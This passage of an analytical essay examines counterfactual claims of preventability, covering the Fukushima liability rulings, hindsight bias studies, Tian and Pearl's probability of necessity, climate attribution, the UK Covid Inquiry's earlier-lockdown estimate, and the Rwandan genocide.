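TEPCO did not find out what this meant for the plant until 2008. An affiliated company then estimated that the highest wave would reach 15.7 metres at the south-east front of the site but stay below ground level on the east front, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022). TEPCO studied countermeasures, then decided to build nothing for the time being and to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the 2002 assessment.

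The tsunami of 11 March 2011 was much larger than the estimate:

| | Assessment and estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude | About 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Depth of water near the main buildings | About 2.6 m or less | Up to about 5.5 m |
| Where the sea came over the site | South-east | South-east and east |

The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami disabled the emergency power. The fuel in the three reactors that had been running overheated, and the plant released large amounts of radioactive material.

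### A wall, or a wall and watertight doors

Evacuees sued the state because the minister responsible had never ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against a tsunami. In September 2020 the Sendai High Court decided in their favour. The evacuees had described fairly specific measures that TEPCO could have taken. The state had neither argued nor shown that the accident would have happened even with those measures, so the judges presumed that they would have prevented it.

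On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court reversed this decision by three votes to one. The majority asked what TEPCO would have done if the minister had given the order. Before the accident, Japanese plants relied on keeping the sea off the site, so TEPCO would very probably have built a seawall designed to stop the wave in the 2008 estimate. Its engineers would have concentrated on the south-east side, where the estimate showed water coming over. But in 2011 a great deal of water also came from the east. The majority concluded that the wall, even with some margin in its design, would probably not have kept the sea out, and that there was a considerable possibility that a similar accident would still have happened.

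That was enough to clear the state, on reasoning similar to the German defence of lawful alternative conduct. The majority did not have to decide whether the minister should have given the order.

The two courts disagree partly about who should lose when the answer is uncertain. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because there was a considerable possibility that the accident would have happened anyway. Under the Sendai judges' presumption, the state would have had to resolve that uncertainty.

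Fukutake points out in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* that Justice Mamoru Miura's dissent runs to 29 pages and the majority's reasoning to six. She was the lead lawyer for one of the groups of evacuees and thought the dissent was right.

Miura started from TEPCO's legal duties. The technical standards covered even extremely rare tsunamis if they were possible, and operators had to assess them using the latest science and leave a safety margin for error. He therefore thought the majority had considered the wrong seawall. The 2008 estimate came from one model of one earthquake, and real waves would differ considerably from it, so a careful engineer would have protected the east side too.

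Papers that TEPCO's engineers prepared in June 2008 support him. According to a Tokyo High Court judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the papers put the wave in front of reactors 1 to 4 at 9.3 metres, only 70 centimetres below the ground on which the reactors stood. A wall that left this side open would have been safe only if the estimate was accurate to within 70 centimetres. The same papers gave a depth of 5.7 metres at the southern edge of the site, so in some places the actual flood differed less from the expected one than the contrast between 2.6 and 5.5 metres suggests.

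Miura also argued that a wall would have taken years to build, and that in the meantime TEPCO would have been running reactors that a known hazard could destroy. It would have had to consider shutting them down temporarily. At the least, it would have had to fit watertight doors and seal the openings around the emergency power equipment, which it could have finished much sooner than the wall. He thought TEPCO should have kept these defences after completing the wall, because a single flood could knock out all the emergency power at once.

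Miura also thought the measures would have worked. The water in 2011 did no significant damage to the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings. It got in through entrances and other openings, almost none of which TEPCO had sealed, yet the buildings still kept some of it out. A wall would have let less water reach the buildings. If the minister had given the order by about July 2003, as Miura thought he should have, TEPCO would have had more than seven and a half years to do the work. Miura would have held the state and TEPCO each liable for the evacuees' whole loss.

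The weakest part of this is the assumption about the doors. Engineers working from the 2008 estimate would have designed many of them for water about half as deep as what came. Miura relied on the safety margin they would have added and on the deeper water that the estimate showed in places. Miura may be right, but nobody designed these doors, so it is hard to be sure.

Miura's objection to the majority's method is stronger. The majority mainly tried to predict what TEPCO would have done, based on the industry's habits. This method gives an industry that has neglected a danger an easy defence, because the less it would have done when ordered to act, the less difference the order would have made. Miura wrote that when people fail to recognise a danger because of their own neglect, that failure should not count against the need for proper measures. The majority also said that nothing known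 before 2011 showed a seawall to be inadequate, but whether that is true depends on what counts as known.

### Knowledge from before the accident

Justice Hiroyuki Kanno agreed with the majority and wrote separately that it would be wrong to hold the state liable for not requiring several layers of defence, including watertight rooms in case the sea got past a wall. Nuclear engineers began to plan for such layers after 2011, but he thought that hardly any expert had seriously argued for them before the accident. He compared the case to a medical or railway accident that a device would have prevented. If no rule or professional standard called for the device, and other hospitals or railway companies did not have it either, the hospital or company was not negligent for lacking it.

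This rule seems fair, but it limits only the choice of alternative, which judges should base on what people knew or could have found out at the time. To decide whether that alternative would have worked, they should use everything they have learned since. The majority followed this approach when it designed the wall from the 2008 estimate and then tested it against the 2011 wave.

Kanno's account of what people knew is easier to dispute. Fukutake points out that a flood had already hit the Blayais nuclear plant in France, and that operators responded by making important rooms watertight as well as building walls. In Japan, the operators of the Tokai Daini and Hamaoka plants had also done some of this work. A month after the Supreme Court's decision, a Tokyo court noted that TEPCO itself had made some parts of Fukushima Daiichi watertight, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling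 blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). Slides for a February 2008 meeting of TEPCO's senior management listed better seals on doors and pipe openings among the measures to study.

None of this quite refutes Kanno's claim that experts did not regard watertight doors as a reliable defence against tsunamis, which could be true even if some plants had such doors. The slides show that TEPCO knew how to seal a building, but they dealt with a smaller wave, of about 7.7 metres, which would have flooded pumps on lower ground near the shore. They do not show that anyone had proposed sealing the reactor buildings against a tsunami that flooded the whole site. But an operator with a duty to follow the latest science cannot wait until a measure is common practice, so what TEPCO could have worked out from its own papers matters more than what the rest of the industry was doing.

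Kanno thought the state should take the largest share of responsibility for helping victims, whether or not anyone had been negligent, because it had promoted nuclear power as national policy. Japanese law already makes the operator pay for nuclear damage without proof of fault, and the state had given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance for this. Kanno's opinion clearly separates the duty to repair from blame, but that does not give every victim what they want. Akiko Morimatsu, who left Fukushima with her children, said that evacuees wanted a ruling that the state was responsible for the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

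### Changing the earthquake instead

Justice Koichi Kusano, who also voted with the majority, was uneasy about excusing the state merely because the wave was larger than the one it had ignored. He therefore considered a different counterfactual, in which the state still did nothing but the earthquake was only as large as the 2002 assessment predicted. If an accident would have happened then too, it might be fair to hold the state liable for the real one, since its neglect would have been enough to let a predictable tsunami destroy the plant.

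Kusano went through the plant reactor by reactor and decided that it would probably have survived:

- The weaker shaking would not have cut off the grid, and most of the equipment for reactors 1 and 2 would have stayed dry.
- Reactor 3 would probably have lost its own grid connection, but because of construction work it was drawing power through reactor 2 that day.
- Reactor 4 would have lost all power, but it was shut for inspection and its fuel was in a storage pool. In the real accident nobody added water to the pool for more than eight days, and the fuel apparently stayed covered.

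An order from the minister would probably not have prevented the accident that happened. The minister could have foreseen a different accident, but that one would probably not have happened even without an order. Kusano concluded that the state's inaction did not cause the accident in any reasonable sense of the word.

His test answers a real problem about luck, since a negligent official does not deserve to escape responsibility because the catastrophe was unusually large. But in applying it he relied on other luck, and he admitted he was horrified that the plant's survival would have depended on which reactor happened to be shut for inspection and where another was getting its power. He kept these facts fixed because they were true on the day and the size of the earthquake did not affect them. He added that such dependence on chance could be a strong reason to find that the state had breached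 its duty, which would make the state responsible on the fourth view.

Later courts have followed the majority. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court rejected another claim against the state. It found that an order would not have prevented the accident, so it did not need to decide whether the 2002 assessment made the tsunami foreseeable, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024). In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits in which lower courts had ordered TEPCO to pay but cleared the state, as *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) records. In September 2026 a court in Osaka held that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen, 张 reported. The plaintiffs had asked for 2.9 billion yen and said they would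 appeal.

### The executives

TEPCO's shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then roughly $97 billion. Just over half was for compensation TEPCO owed victims, and the rest was for decontamination, decommissioning the reactors and dealing with contaminated water.

The District Court found it highly probable that the accident would have been avoided if these four had ordered protective measures promptly. Less than a month earlier, the Supreme Court majority had found that a wall would probably have failed. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the District Court also considered watertight rooms.

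The fifth director had neglected the same duty, but only from about July 2010, some eight months before the accident. A measure that took two years to install would not have been ready in time. The judges were not satisfied that orders given so late would have prevented the accident, so he owed nothing.

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. It accepted that directors must protect a plant against any tsunami they can foresee causing a severe accident. But it held that the prospect of such a tsunami had to be firm enough to create a duty to act. In deciding this, the judges weighed the enormous damage a nuclear accident does against TEPCO's obligation to supply electricity. Newsday (2025) reported that they did not regard the 2002 assessment as urgent and found the executives' lack of urgency understandable.

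There was evidence for this. The High Court recorded that disaster officials in the Cabinet Office had objected to the assessment before its publication and had a caution added to the preface. In 2003 the body that published the assessment graded its confidence in the prediction, giving an A for the size of the earthquake but only a C, meaning fairly low, for its location and likelihood. In another study, from 2004, TEPCO put the chance of a 10-metre wave at reactor 4 at just under one in 100,000 a year. This was far lower than the 20 per cent in the assessment, partly because the assessment's figure covered the whole trench. However, the judges warned that the study's method was not yet ready for practical use.

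In a 2004 survey, however, seismologists gave an average weight of 60 per cent to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40 per cent to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima. Miura also argued, convincingly, that a C for reliability reflects a lack of data and is not a reason to think the danger small. If an accident could empty whole towns, such uncertainty is a reason to take cheap precautions early and to investigate the danger quickly.

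Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, prefers the District Court's ruling for a similar reason. He argues that the warning reached the directors, and that they looked for other opinions that would justify delay and save money. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, complained that under the High Court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable, since it is still impossible to predict earthquakes. His complaint goes too far, because experts can agree that a danger exists without being able to predict when it will happen. According to Hamabe, the High Court itself suggested that TEPCO's present directors might be liable if such an accident happened again. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

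The criminal case also depended on foreseeability. Newsday reported that in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former executives, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, because a tsunami of that size had been unforeseeable. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024.

The alternative in that case was to stop the plant. As Chuo University (2024) explains, the lower courts had held that the executives could not foresee the tsunami clearly enough to be required to stop it. Drivers know they might cause an accident, and surgeons know they might make a mistake. They must take care, but a vague unease does not oblige them to give up driving or operating. This reasoning is sensible, but it shows only that the executives did not have to shut the plant, and it leaves open whether they knew enough to be required to buy doors.

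In 2012, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident a "manmade disaster", and JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* treats the High Court's decision as contradicting that finding. But the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and faults in the whole regulatory system. As at Edenville Dam, such a finding does not necessarily mean that any one person could have prevented the accident.

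### Who picks the precaution

In *Untaken Precautions* (1989), the American law professor Mark Grady argued that the most important step in a negligence case is choosing which alternative to compare with the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff names a precaution that the defendant did not take, and the court asks whether it would have been worth its cost and whether it would have prevented the harm. Courts do not work out an ideal level of care and compare the defendant with it. Plaintiffs can name any precaution, so they choose the one that gives them the best chance of winning.

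Their choice usually involves a trade-off. It is easy to show that a defendant should have taken a cheap precaution, but often hard to show that it would have been enough. A drastic precaution would clearly have worked, but it is harder to argue that anyone had to take it. The alternatives in the Fukushima cases follow this pattern fairly well:

| Alternative | Would it have worked? | What did someone have to accept beforehand? |
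|---|---|---|
| A seawall built to the 2008 estimate | Probably not, according to the Supreme Court majority | That the estimate was sound enough to build to |
| A wider seawall and watertight doors | Probably, according to Miura | That the wave might also exceed the estimate, or come before the wall was ready |
| Shutting the plant until it was safe | Very probably, if early enough | That the danger justified giving up a large supply of electricity |

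Shutting the plant would have been expensive. Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant nearby generated the equivalent of about 23 per cent of the electricity used in TEPCO's area in 2008. The prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so they had good reason to prefer a shutdown, which nobody could argue would have failed. But this alternative also required them to prove the most about what the executives could foresee.

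A defendant who can choose the alternative will tend to choose one that would have failed. In the evacuees' case, the plaintiffs proposed walls and watertight doors together. The state replied that TEPCO would have built a wall to the south, which would have been useless against the actual wave. The majority tested something very like the state's wall, so the plaintiffs effectively lost the choice of alternative.

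A plaintiff should have to stick to one alternative throughout, and a defendant who replies that he would have done something less effective should have to show that the lesser measure would have met his duty. The requirement on defendants might not have changed the result in 2022, but it would have forced the majority to answer Miura's reading of the technical standards, which it did not discuss.

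### Judging after the event

Even a plaintiff who sticks to one alternative has an advantage, because she chooses the precaution after learning how the harm happened. Before March 2011, TEPCO had to consider earthquakes, equipment failures and many other hazards, but afterwards it was obvious which doors had mattered.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. The group that was not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while the group told that the British had won put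 it at 57 per cent. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still could not ignore it.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied this to negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood, which was worth taking only if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. One group decided beforehand, as if at a public hearing. Another group saw the same evidence as jurors in a trial after a flood. Of the people deciding beforehand, 24 per cent wanted the precaution, but 57 per cent of the jurors thought the city had been negligent not to take it. A city could therefore follow the advice most people would give beforehand and still be found negligent by most jurors after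 a flood.

Kamin and Rachlinski also tried to correct the bias. A third group heard the same trial, with a warning about hindsight and a request to think of other ways events could have turned out. These additions made no real difference, and 56 per cent of this group found the city negligent.

The basic effect is well established. Chen and colleagues found it again in 2021 when they repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people. Judges show it too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked American federal magistrate judges which result had been most likely in an appeal, and the judges tended to pick the one they had been told occurred. But the same researchers later found that knowing what a search had turned up made little difference to judges' rulings on whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Legal rules and practice may protect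 judges from the effect in some kinds of decision.

Some methods have reduced the bias more than a simple warning does. In 1988 Arkes and colleagues reduced it in neuropsychologists who had learned a patient's diagnosis by asking them to write down a reason why each of the other possible diagnoses might have been correct. In 1998 Stallard and Worthington found that a defence lawyer could reduce it in mock jurors by urging them, in a closing speech, not to second-guess decisions the defendant had made without knowing the outcome.

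Courts can also limit the damage by relying on standards that people set before the event. For example, a court can compare a hospital's practice with what other hospitals did at the time, which was not influenced by knowledge of the outcome. Kanno's rule about the knowledge and practice of the time gives the state this kind of protection. The drawback, as Miura described, is that a whole industry may have been careless.

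A better safeguard against hindsight is to look at how other people responded to the same warning before they knew the outcome. Papers from June 2008 record that the company that ran Tokai Daini was planning its defences on the basis of the 2002 assessment, while Tohoku Electric, a utility further north, was about to ask experts whether it could leave the assessment out. TEPCO's own civil engineers thought the company could not ignore it, and had calculated that a wall would need to be about 10 metres high to keep the sea off the site by itself. They all made these judgments nearly three years before the tsunami, so hindsight cannot explain them. The judgments show that it was reasonable to act on the warning in 2008. They are weaker evidence that it was unreasonable to wait, because at least one other utility was also considering waiting.

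## Whether the counterfactual can be tested

We cannot show from what other utilities did in 2008 that a wider seawall and watertight doors would have saved Fukushima Daiichi, because nobody built them there. Every claim that a catastrophe was avoidable has this difficulty. We can't observe what would have happened to the same town or power station if the agent had acted differently. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

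Some counterfactuals are still much easier to check than others. The easiest concern things that happen often enough for someone to run an experiment.

### What an experiment can show

Suppose a government draws lots to choose 100 of 200 similar dams for inspection. Of the inspected dams, 40 fail, compared with 50 of the others. Because the lottery made the two groups alike in other respects, only the inspections or chance can account for the difference.

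A woman whose house stood below one of the uninspected dams wants to know whether an inspection would have saved it. Her question is about the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that her dam would have held if someone had inspected it, given that nobody did and it failed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined this quantity mathematically, and in 2000 he and Jin Tian worked out what can be learned about it from data.

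One in five seems the obvious answer, since inspections would have cut the 50 failures by ten. But this assumes that an inspection never causes a failure, and it might. An inspector could order the owner to lower the lake, and if the water drops too quickly the wet slope behind it can slip. The same experimental results are compatible with very different accounts of what inspections do:

| How a dam would behave | Number in 100 if inspections never cause a failure | Number in 100 if they cause as many as the results allow |
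|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 40 | 0 |
| Fails only if nobody inspects it | 10 | 50 |
| Fails only if someone inspects it | 0 | 40 |
| Holds either way | 50 | 10 |

In both columns, 50 dams fail without an inspection and 40 fail with one. But an inspection would have saved ten of those 50 dams in the first column and all 50 in the second. The woman's probability of necessity could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 1.

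Tian and Pearl's general result is as follows. Let p₁ be the rate of harm without the precaution and p₀ the rate with it. If exposure is as good as random, the probability of necessity (PN) lies within these bounds:

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

Here the lower bound is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. The upper formula gives 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the upper bound is 1. A larger experiment would not narrow the range, because the two columns would still give the same failure rates.

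The answer is 0.2 under the added assumption of monotonicity, which means that the precaution never causes the harm it is meant to prevent. The probability of necessity is then 1 − p₀/p₁, which exceeds the 50 per cent that English courts usually require only if the harm is more than twice as common without the precaution. Monotonicity is often reasonable, but only knowledge of how the precaution works can support it, because the experimental results fit both columns equally well.

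A trial also could not distinguish the two treatments that Richens and colleagues imagined, because the same number of patients die after each, even though only one treatment kills anyone.

A second source of data can sometimes settle the matter. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who go without. A survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take it finds two deaths among 1,000 users and 28 among 1,000 non-users. According to the trial, if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died. The non-users account for all 28, so without the drug no user would have died. Apart from sampling error, the drug must have killed both users who died, even though it looked almost harmless in the trial and users in the survey died less often than non-users.

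### Heatwaves

Climate scientists can't run a randomized experiment on the climate, but they can simulate the weather many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the gases people have added. They count how often an event like the one that happened occurs in each set of simulations to estimate its probability with the added gases (p₁) and without them (p₀). They then calculate 1 − p₀/p₁, the fraction of attributable risk. In 2016 Alexis Hannart, Pearl and colleagues showed that this fraction equals the probability of necessity if warming never prevents an event of that kind.

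The method has been applied to the European heatwave of 2003. With human influence on the climate, the chance of such a hot summer was about one in 125 a year, compared with about one in 1,250 without it. The probability of necessity is therefore about 0.9, meaning the heatwave would very probably not have happened without human influence. The emissions were far from sufficient to cause it, since such a summer remained rare even with them.

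The result of a counterfactual test depends on how one describes the outcome. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one group of scientists concluded that natural variation mainly explained its intensity. Another calculated about an 80 per cent probability that Moscow's July temperature record would not have occurred without warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both findings could be right. Warming had added only a little to the temperature, but it had made a heatwave of that size about three times as likely.

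These estimates deserve some trust because people can test a climate model on weather it was not built to reproduce, for example by checking whether it produces hot summers about as often as they appear in the records. The test is stricter for large heatwaves than for local storms, which the models simulate less well. The method works best for human emissions as a whole. If the simulations left out only Switzerland's emissions, a thousandth of the world's total, p₀ would be almost the same as p₁, and the probability of necessity would be close to zero.

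### A week in March 2020

Scientists can also describe the spread of an epidemic with equations, but the spread depends on how people behave. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government relied mainly on advice. On 16 March 2020 it asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. On 23 March it ordered everyone to stay at home.

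The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on these decisions in November 2025. The executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown beginning on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

The number comes from a team at Imperial College London. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, reconstructed the epidemic in three steps:

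1. They wrote equations for how people in each of England's seven health service regions caught the virus, went into hospital, recovered or died, with care homes treated separately.
2. They fitted the equations to data on deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibody surveys. The rate of transmission could rise or fall in a straight line between the dates of important policy changes, and could change direction only on those dates.
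3. They ran the fitted epidemic again with the first lockdown a week earlier, and then with it a week later.

| First lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| On 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The difference between the first two rows is 23,000 deaths, or 47 per cent. Subtracting the ends of the first range from 48,600 gives a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved. This range is rough, because the 48,600 is itself an estimate.

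Ferguson, the head of the Imperial team, gave the 48 per cent figure in evidence (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023) as the reduction in deaths up to the end of November 2020, not 1 July. The percentages for the two dates are so close that the mix-up hardly matters.

Ferguson's explanation of the number is more puzzling. He thought infections were doubling about every four days in mid-March, which multiplies them by 3.4 in a week, so introducing every measure a week earlier might be expected to prevent about 70 per cent of the deaths. Ferguson wrote that the model's reduction was smaller because fewer infections in the spring would have made the autumn wave grow slightly faster. But the autumn wave cannot have affected deaths before 1 July. Something else in the model must have limited the reduction, perhaps the care homes, where infections kept rising during the lockdown.

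### What the model held fixed

Knock and colleagues changed the dates of the measures and kept their estimated effects. This assumes that people would have responded similarly to the same instructions a week earlier. By 23 March, the public had seen a week of alarming news. On 9 March, only four days after England's first death, people might have been less willing to stay at home. If so, the model overestimates the lives saved.

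People can also change their behaviour before anyone tells them to. Ferguson accepted that voluntary changes may have been important throughout the pandemic. His team had compared Britain with Denmark, which locked down, and Sweden, which relied mostly on recommendations. Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as Danes did, though the epidemic took longer to shrink in Sweden. He wrote that "we will never know" whether a more voluntary approach could have worked in Britain.

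In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which supervises official statistics in the UK, wrote to the Inquiry about the 23,000 figure. In the letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) made two objections to the executive summary, but said he was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions about when the lockdown should have begun. The letter was advisory because the report was outside his office's legal remit.

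He thought the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the result was. The range around an estimate covers only part of the uncertainty, and the rest comes from assumptions modellers have to make.

His other objection was that the number referred to a different scenario from the one in the executive summary. Ferguson had confirmed to his office that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, so people in the model began to reduce their contacts on 9 March and the lockdown followed on the 16th. The executive summary described a lockdown on 16 March with no new measures in the week before.

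As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 new infections a day on 9 March. That daily number would triple in a week with no new measures, but grow by only half in a week of voluntary measures.

| | 9 to 16 March | 16 to 23 March | Daily infections when lockdown begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | No new measures | Voluntary measures | 4,500 |
| The model's scenario | Voluntary measures | Lockdown | 1,500 |
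| The executive summary's scenario | No new measures | Lockdown | 3,000 |

Deaths after the start of a lockdown depend roughly on how many people are catching the virus when it starts. On these numbers, the model's scenario cuts new infections at that point by two-thirds, while the executive summary's scenario cuts them by one-third. If the voluntary measures had done nothing, infections would have tripled in every week without a lockdown, and both scenarios would cut them by two-thirds. The more the voluntary measures slowed the spread, the further 23,000 is from the right answer to the Inquiry's question.

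Connah (2026) replied for the Inquiry on the same day, in a letter also headed *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and that the executive summary had not expressed the uncertainty well enough. He pointed to the more cautious wording in the main report, where an earlier lockdown "could have" led to an estimated 23,000 fewer deaths. He said the Inquiry had since introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries and would publish his letter beside the report.

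Connah conceded much less on the second objection. He wrote that the Imperial paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures moved too, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". He did not offer another number. The first point is fair, since Ferguson's own witness statement describes the scenario only as moving the lockdown from 23 March to 16 March. This explains the Inquiry's mistake, but 23,000 is still not an estimate of the effect of moving the lockdown alone.

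He also argued that the finding did not rest on one model, because Hallett had accepted the consensus of the evidence that a lockdown a week earlier was right and would have saved many thousands of lives. That is a reasonable defence of the broader finding. When infections are growing quickly, reducing contact sooner saves lives whether or not the details of the Imperial model are right.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's publications also differ in how confident they sound. The *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* uses the phrase "modelling shows", while Hallett, in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, said that "the evidence suggests" the same reduction and that the delay "may have cost lives". The version with "established" was the least accurate, although it was the most quotable.

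Hallett also claimed that if the measures of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. This partly conflicts with her first claim. If voluntary measures could have controlled the epidemic, those in place during the week before the lockdown were probably already reducing transmission substantially, and replacing them with a lockdown would have saved fewer than 23,000 lives. Both claims may be true, but they cannot both be true in their strongest forms.

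### When infections began to fall

Researchers dispute the effect of that voluntary week. Knock and colleagues found that until the lockdown each infected person was passing the virus to more than one other on average, so the epidemic was still growing. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, thinks infections were already falling before the lockdown.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, used the number of people who died in hospital each day to estimate when they had been infected. Half of those who die of COVID-19 do so within about 23 days of infection. Allowing for the range of delays between infection and death, Wood and colleagues found a smooth curve of daily infections that would reproduce the deaths, and it peaked before the lockdown.

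A large survey gives a similar result without using deaths. Researchers tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms had started. Assuming 5.8 days between infection and symptoms, the survey data place the peak in infections slightly earlier than the death data do. Some people had probably mistaken another illness for COVID-19, but Wood and colleagues calculated that there were too few such cases to explain the whole fall after the peak.

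They also think the Imperial model gave a different result because it let transmission change direction only on chosen policy dates, which they consider too rigid to follow what happened before and after the lockdown. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) independently rebuilt the model, let transmission vary more freely, and changed several of the assumed rates to match the studies the Imperial team had cited. According to Wood and colleagues, infections in the rebuilt model also peaked before the lockdown.

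Imperial's researchers can reply that other groups also found that it took a lockdown to make the epidemic shrink, and Knock and colleagues cite other British studies that did. But agreement between models is weak support if they share an assumption. One influential model from Cambridge kept the rate of contact constant until the lockdown, so infections in the model were bound to rise until that day.

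A better reply uses the hospital figures in Ferguson's statement. English hospitals reported 2,836 newly diagnosed patients in the week of 16 to 22 March and 9,117 the following week, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 days. The average delay from infection to admission was about nine days, so most of these patients had caught the virus between about 7 and 20 March. Such rapid growth makes it unlikely that infections peaked well before the lockdown. They could still have peaked in the last few days before it, and Ferguson allowed that the measures of 16 March might have slowed the growth by then. He also recalled that a planning scenario his team worked on in late March had overestimated the effect of those measures and put the peak too early.

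Even if Wood is right, an earlier lockdown would probably have saved lives. His group accepts that lockdowns made infections fall faster than they might have otherwise, and on 16 March a great many people were catching the virus. His results are evidence against the claim that only a lockdown could have made infections start to fall. They also suggest that 23,000 is too high for a lockdown on 16 March without earlier voluntary measures, because on his account the voluntary week achieved a lot.

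Wood and colleagues also object to counting only deaths from COVID-19. They argue that the economic damage from restrictions may shorten many lives, and estimate that each year of life the British response saved cost more than ten times what the health service normally accepts for a new drug. That estimate covers the whole response, so it is of little use for judging a single week, and an earlier lockdown might have been shorter and cheaper. But "fewer deaths by 1 July" is still a narrow outcome. Knock and colleagues themselves noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner.

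The best test of such a model is whether it correctly predicts what happens under a policy that a government then adopts. In one example from Wood and colleagues, an Imperial team projected in early 2020 that about 35,000 people would die in Sweden's first wave if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 died. Ferguson rejects a similar criticism of the same study because the milder scenario assumed much smaller reductions in contact than Swedes made. That is a fair defence of the equations, but it also means that the team could calculate the effect of a given change in behaviour without having a reliable way to predict how much people would change without orders.

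The second example is from December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading and scientific advisers warned that England might need new restrictions. The government did not lock down again, and hospitals had far fewer patients than in the projections the advisers relied on most. A group at Warwick had included a scenario in which Omicron was only a tenth as severe as the previous variant. The range for that scenario did cover what happened, but the advisers had not presented it as likely. The main error this time seems to have been about the virus more than the public's behaviour.

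### When there is no model

Many claims about catastrophes concern wars and massacres, for which nobody has useful mathematical models. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for separating counterfactuals that deserve to be taken seriously from those that merely suit the speaker.

The Rwandan genocide is a good test case. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. He has long maintained that he could have stopped the killing with about 5,000 well-equipped troops and permission to use force.

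| Criterion | What it requires | A question it raises about Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what result would follow | When do the 5,000 arrive, and does "stopped" mean that nobody else dies? |
| Logical consistency | Each step must be compatible with the others and with the initial change | If governments had been willing to fight in April, would the extremists have known it and acted differently? |
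| Minimal rewriting of history | Alter as few known facts as possible | Which government sends the troops, and why does it change its mind? |
| Consistency with theory | The steps must fit well-established theories | Do militias usually give way to a small professional force? |
| Consistency with statistics | The steps must fit well-established statistical patterns | How quickly do armies fly forces of this size to an inland country? |
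| Projectability | The reasoning must have other implications that one can check | Where soldiers did protect people in Rwanda, did the killers hold back? |

In 1998, Scott Feil, an American colonel, made the claim about 5,000 troops more exact in a report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, written after a panel of senior officers had discussed the question. He concluded that 5,000 trained soldiers with air support could have made a great difference if they had arrived between about 7 and 21 April. They could have controlled the capital, Kigali, and kept the violence from spreading through the countryside. This version of the claim is clear because it specifies the force, the period and how the force would have worked.

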